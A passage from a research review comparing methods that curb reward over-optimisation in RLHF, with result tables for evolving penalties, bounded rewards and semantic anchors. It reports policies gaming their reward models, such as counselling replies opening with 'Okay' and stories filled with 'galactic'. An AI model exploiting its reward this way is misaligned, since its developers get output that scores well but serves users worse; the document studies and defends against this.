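| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5-3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

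On AlpacaFarm, ordinary training made both policies worse, which is clear over-optimisation. The new method improved them, although the gain for the 3-billion-parameter policy was within the variation between runs. It made no difference to summaries from Qwen2.5-1.5B, where another method did much better.

Ono and colleagues also plotted gold reward against KL divergence for summaries. With ordinary training, gold reward peaked at about 100 nats and then collapsed. Even that peak was below what the new method reached at the end of training, so stopping ordinary training early would not have matched it. The new method still needs a KL penalty, because with a very weak one (β = 0.001) gold reward collapsed with or without the method. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the gold win rate, which developers normally can't measure.

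### Penalties written during training

The methods so far use fixed rules, whereas Baldo and colleagues have a language model watch for artefacts as they appear. Every five training steps, it reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their rewards and looks for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to encourage. It can then write one new penalty, provided that it finds evidence in answers to at least two prompts. A smaller language model checks every new answer against the current list. The training reward is

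r − λ · (number of penalties that apply),

with λ = 0.5. When none of the sampled answers triggers a penalty, the system drops it from the list.

The experiments covered clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model for counselling was trained on psychologists' preferences. The external benchmarks were MindEval, which covers mental-health conversations, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing.

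| Training | MindEval, peak | MindEval, end | EQ-Bench, peak | EQ-Bench, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the model was trained on the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while scores on both benchmarks fell. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With the penalties, benchmark scores peaked higher and then fell much less. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the MindEval results in the table, but scores from a different judge, Kimi K3, showed a similar gap at the end of training (4.06 with the penalties, 3.54 without).

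The penalised policy's advantage over the best checkpoint of ordinary training was mostly in style. Late in training, it scored 3.66 on MindEval's measure of natural, unformulaic language, compared with 3.29 for that checkpoint. On clinical accuracy, the penalised policy scored 3.73 and the checkpoint scored 3.66.

The method is probably least useful against rare errors. If one answer in 1,000 contained a dangerous claim, a sample of 32 answers would include such a claim only about 3% of the time. Repeated openings and overused words are much easier to find.

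Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 training pairs in which the preferred answer triggered none of the penalties and the rejected one triggered at least one. The new reward model was about as accurate on test pairs as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%), and a policy trained against it still over-optimised, this time exploiting mostly different behaviours. Correcting a list of known artefacts was not enough. Supporters of SAS could argue that it targets artefacts in general, but testing this would require reinforcement learning against an SAS reward model.

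### Limiting the size of the reward

A simpler option is to limit how much the policy gains from very high rewards. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reward r with σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the sigmoid function and r_ref is the reward of a reference answer. An answer that scores 3 above the reference then earns 0.95, and one that scores 6 above it earns 0.998, so the policy has almost nothing to gain from the extra 3 points. The ranking of answers doesn't change, so the method doesn't affect best-of-N selection.

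One study trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare its answers with the starting policy's. Under ordinary training, the win rate fell once the proxy reward passed about 6. Training with a bounded reward gave the highest win rate of the methods compared after one pass through the data, and the win rate stayed high through a second pass. It also won more often than a run with a KL penalty ten times as strong, although the two reached similar proxy rewards. Penalising large rewards while training the reward model did not prevent reward hacking.

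This result is relevant to Zhou and colleagues' ceiling on reward margins, which also works mainly by limiting the size of the reward. If that size is what matters, developers can limit it without computing how similar the answers are.

### How the semantic methods compare

The table sets the semantic methods first. "Curve" means that the study followed quality as optimisation continued and saw ordinary training fail.

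| Method | New information | Reinforcement learning and judge | What developers must tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | How well an answer predicts its prompt | None; best-of-8 only | Strength, safety threshold, starting point |
| Margin ceiling | Similarity of two answers | PPO, GPT-4; end of training only | Three constants |
| Sem-DPO | Similarity of prompt and rewrite | None; DPO with automatic image scores | Strength of the weights |
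| Wasserstein penalty | Distances between tokens | PPO, GPT-4; main results after one pass | Penalty strength, approximation settings |
| Text-generation loss | None | PPO, gold reward model; curve | Weight of the extra loss |
| Information bottleneck | None | PPO, GPT-4; curve | Information cost, distance penalty |
| Gradient penalty | None | Yes, GPT-4.1 Nano and exact answers; curve | Penalty strength, size of trial step |
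| Sign robustness | None | Yes, gold model; curve | Caution, KL penalty |
| Evolving penalties | A language model's reading of current answers | Yes, outside benchmarks; curve | Penalty weight, two models and their instructions |
| Bounded reward | None | PPO, DeepSeek-V3; curve | Reference answers, KL penalty |

"None" means the method needs no source beyond the preference data, the reward model and the policy, though the text-generation loss preserves pre-training knowledge that ordinary reward training would partly destroy. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, only new information about quality can raise the limit on a policy's gains. If that is right, semantic scores may have an advantage over all the other methods except evolving penalties. But SAS separated preferred from rejected answers no better than chance.

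The non-semantic methods have much better evidence from reinforcement learning than the semantic ones. In each of these studies, ordinary training led to over-optimisation and the method reduced it, which has not been shown for any of the four semantic methods in the table. However, several of the judges had also labelled the training data, and the non-semantic methods need some tuning. SAS needs at least as much tuning as most of them. It has a strength and a threshold to set, and Lu and colleagues also leave the offset off during the first pass through the data to keep training stable.

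As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have compared any of those four semantic methods with one of the non-semantic methods on the same task. The studies of the non-semantic methods use no semantic anchor as a baseline, and Lu and colleagues compared SAS only with ordinary training and RRM.

RewardBench is the nearest thing to a shared test. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 700,000 pairs, apparently the same collection from which Lu and colleagues drew their 70,000. The text-generation loss raised average accuracy over the four categories from 84.7% to 87.0%, and SAS raised its larger model's average by the same 2.3 points. The results differed mainly in safety, where accuracy rose 1.6 points with the text-generation loss and fell 1.5 with SAS. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different language models and different amounts of data,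 but it provides no evidence that measuring meaning produced a larger gain.

Comparing results between papers can easily mislead. Ackermann et al. and Ono et al. both trained Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts and judged it with the same gold reward model. Ordinary training with a KL penalty won 62.2% of comparisons in the first study but only 21.0% in the second. The method tested in the second study won 60.0%, slightly less than ordinary training won in the first.

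A useful experiment would train four reward models on the same pairs: an ordinary one, one with SAS, one with the text-generation loss, and one with both. Developers could then train a policy against each reward model, continuing well past the point where the ordinary one fails. The fourth matters because the two regularisers can work together, so SAS could be worth adding even if it is weaker on its own.
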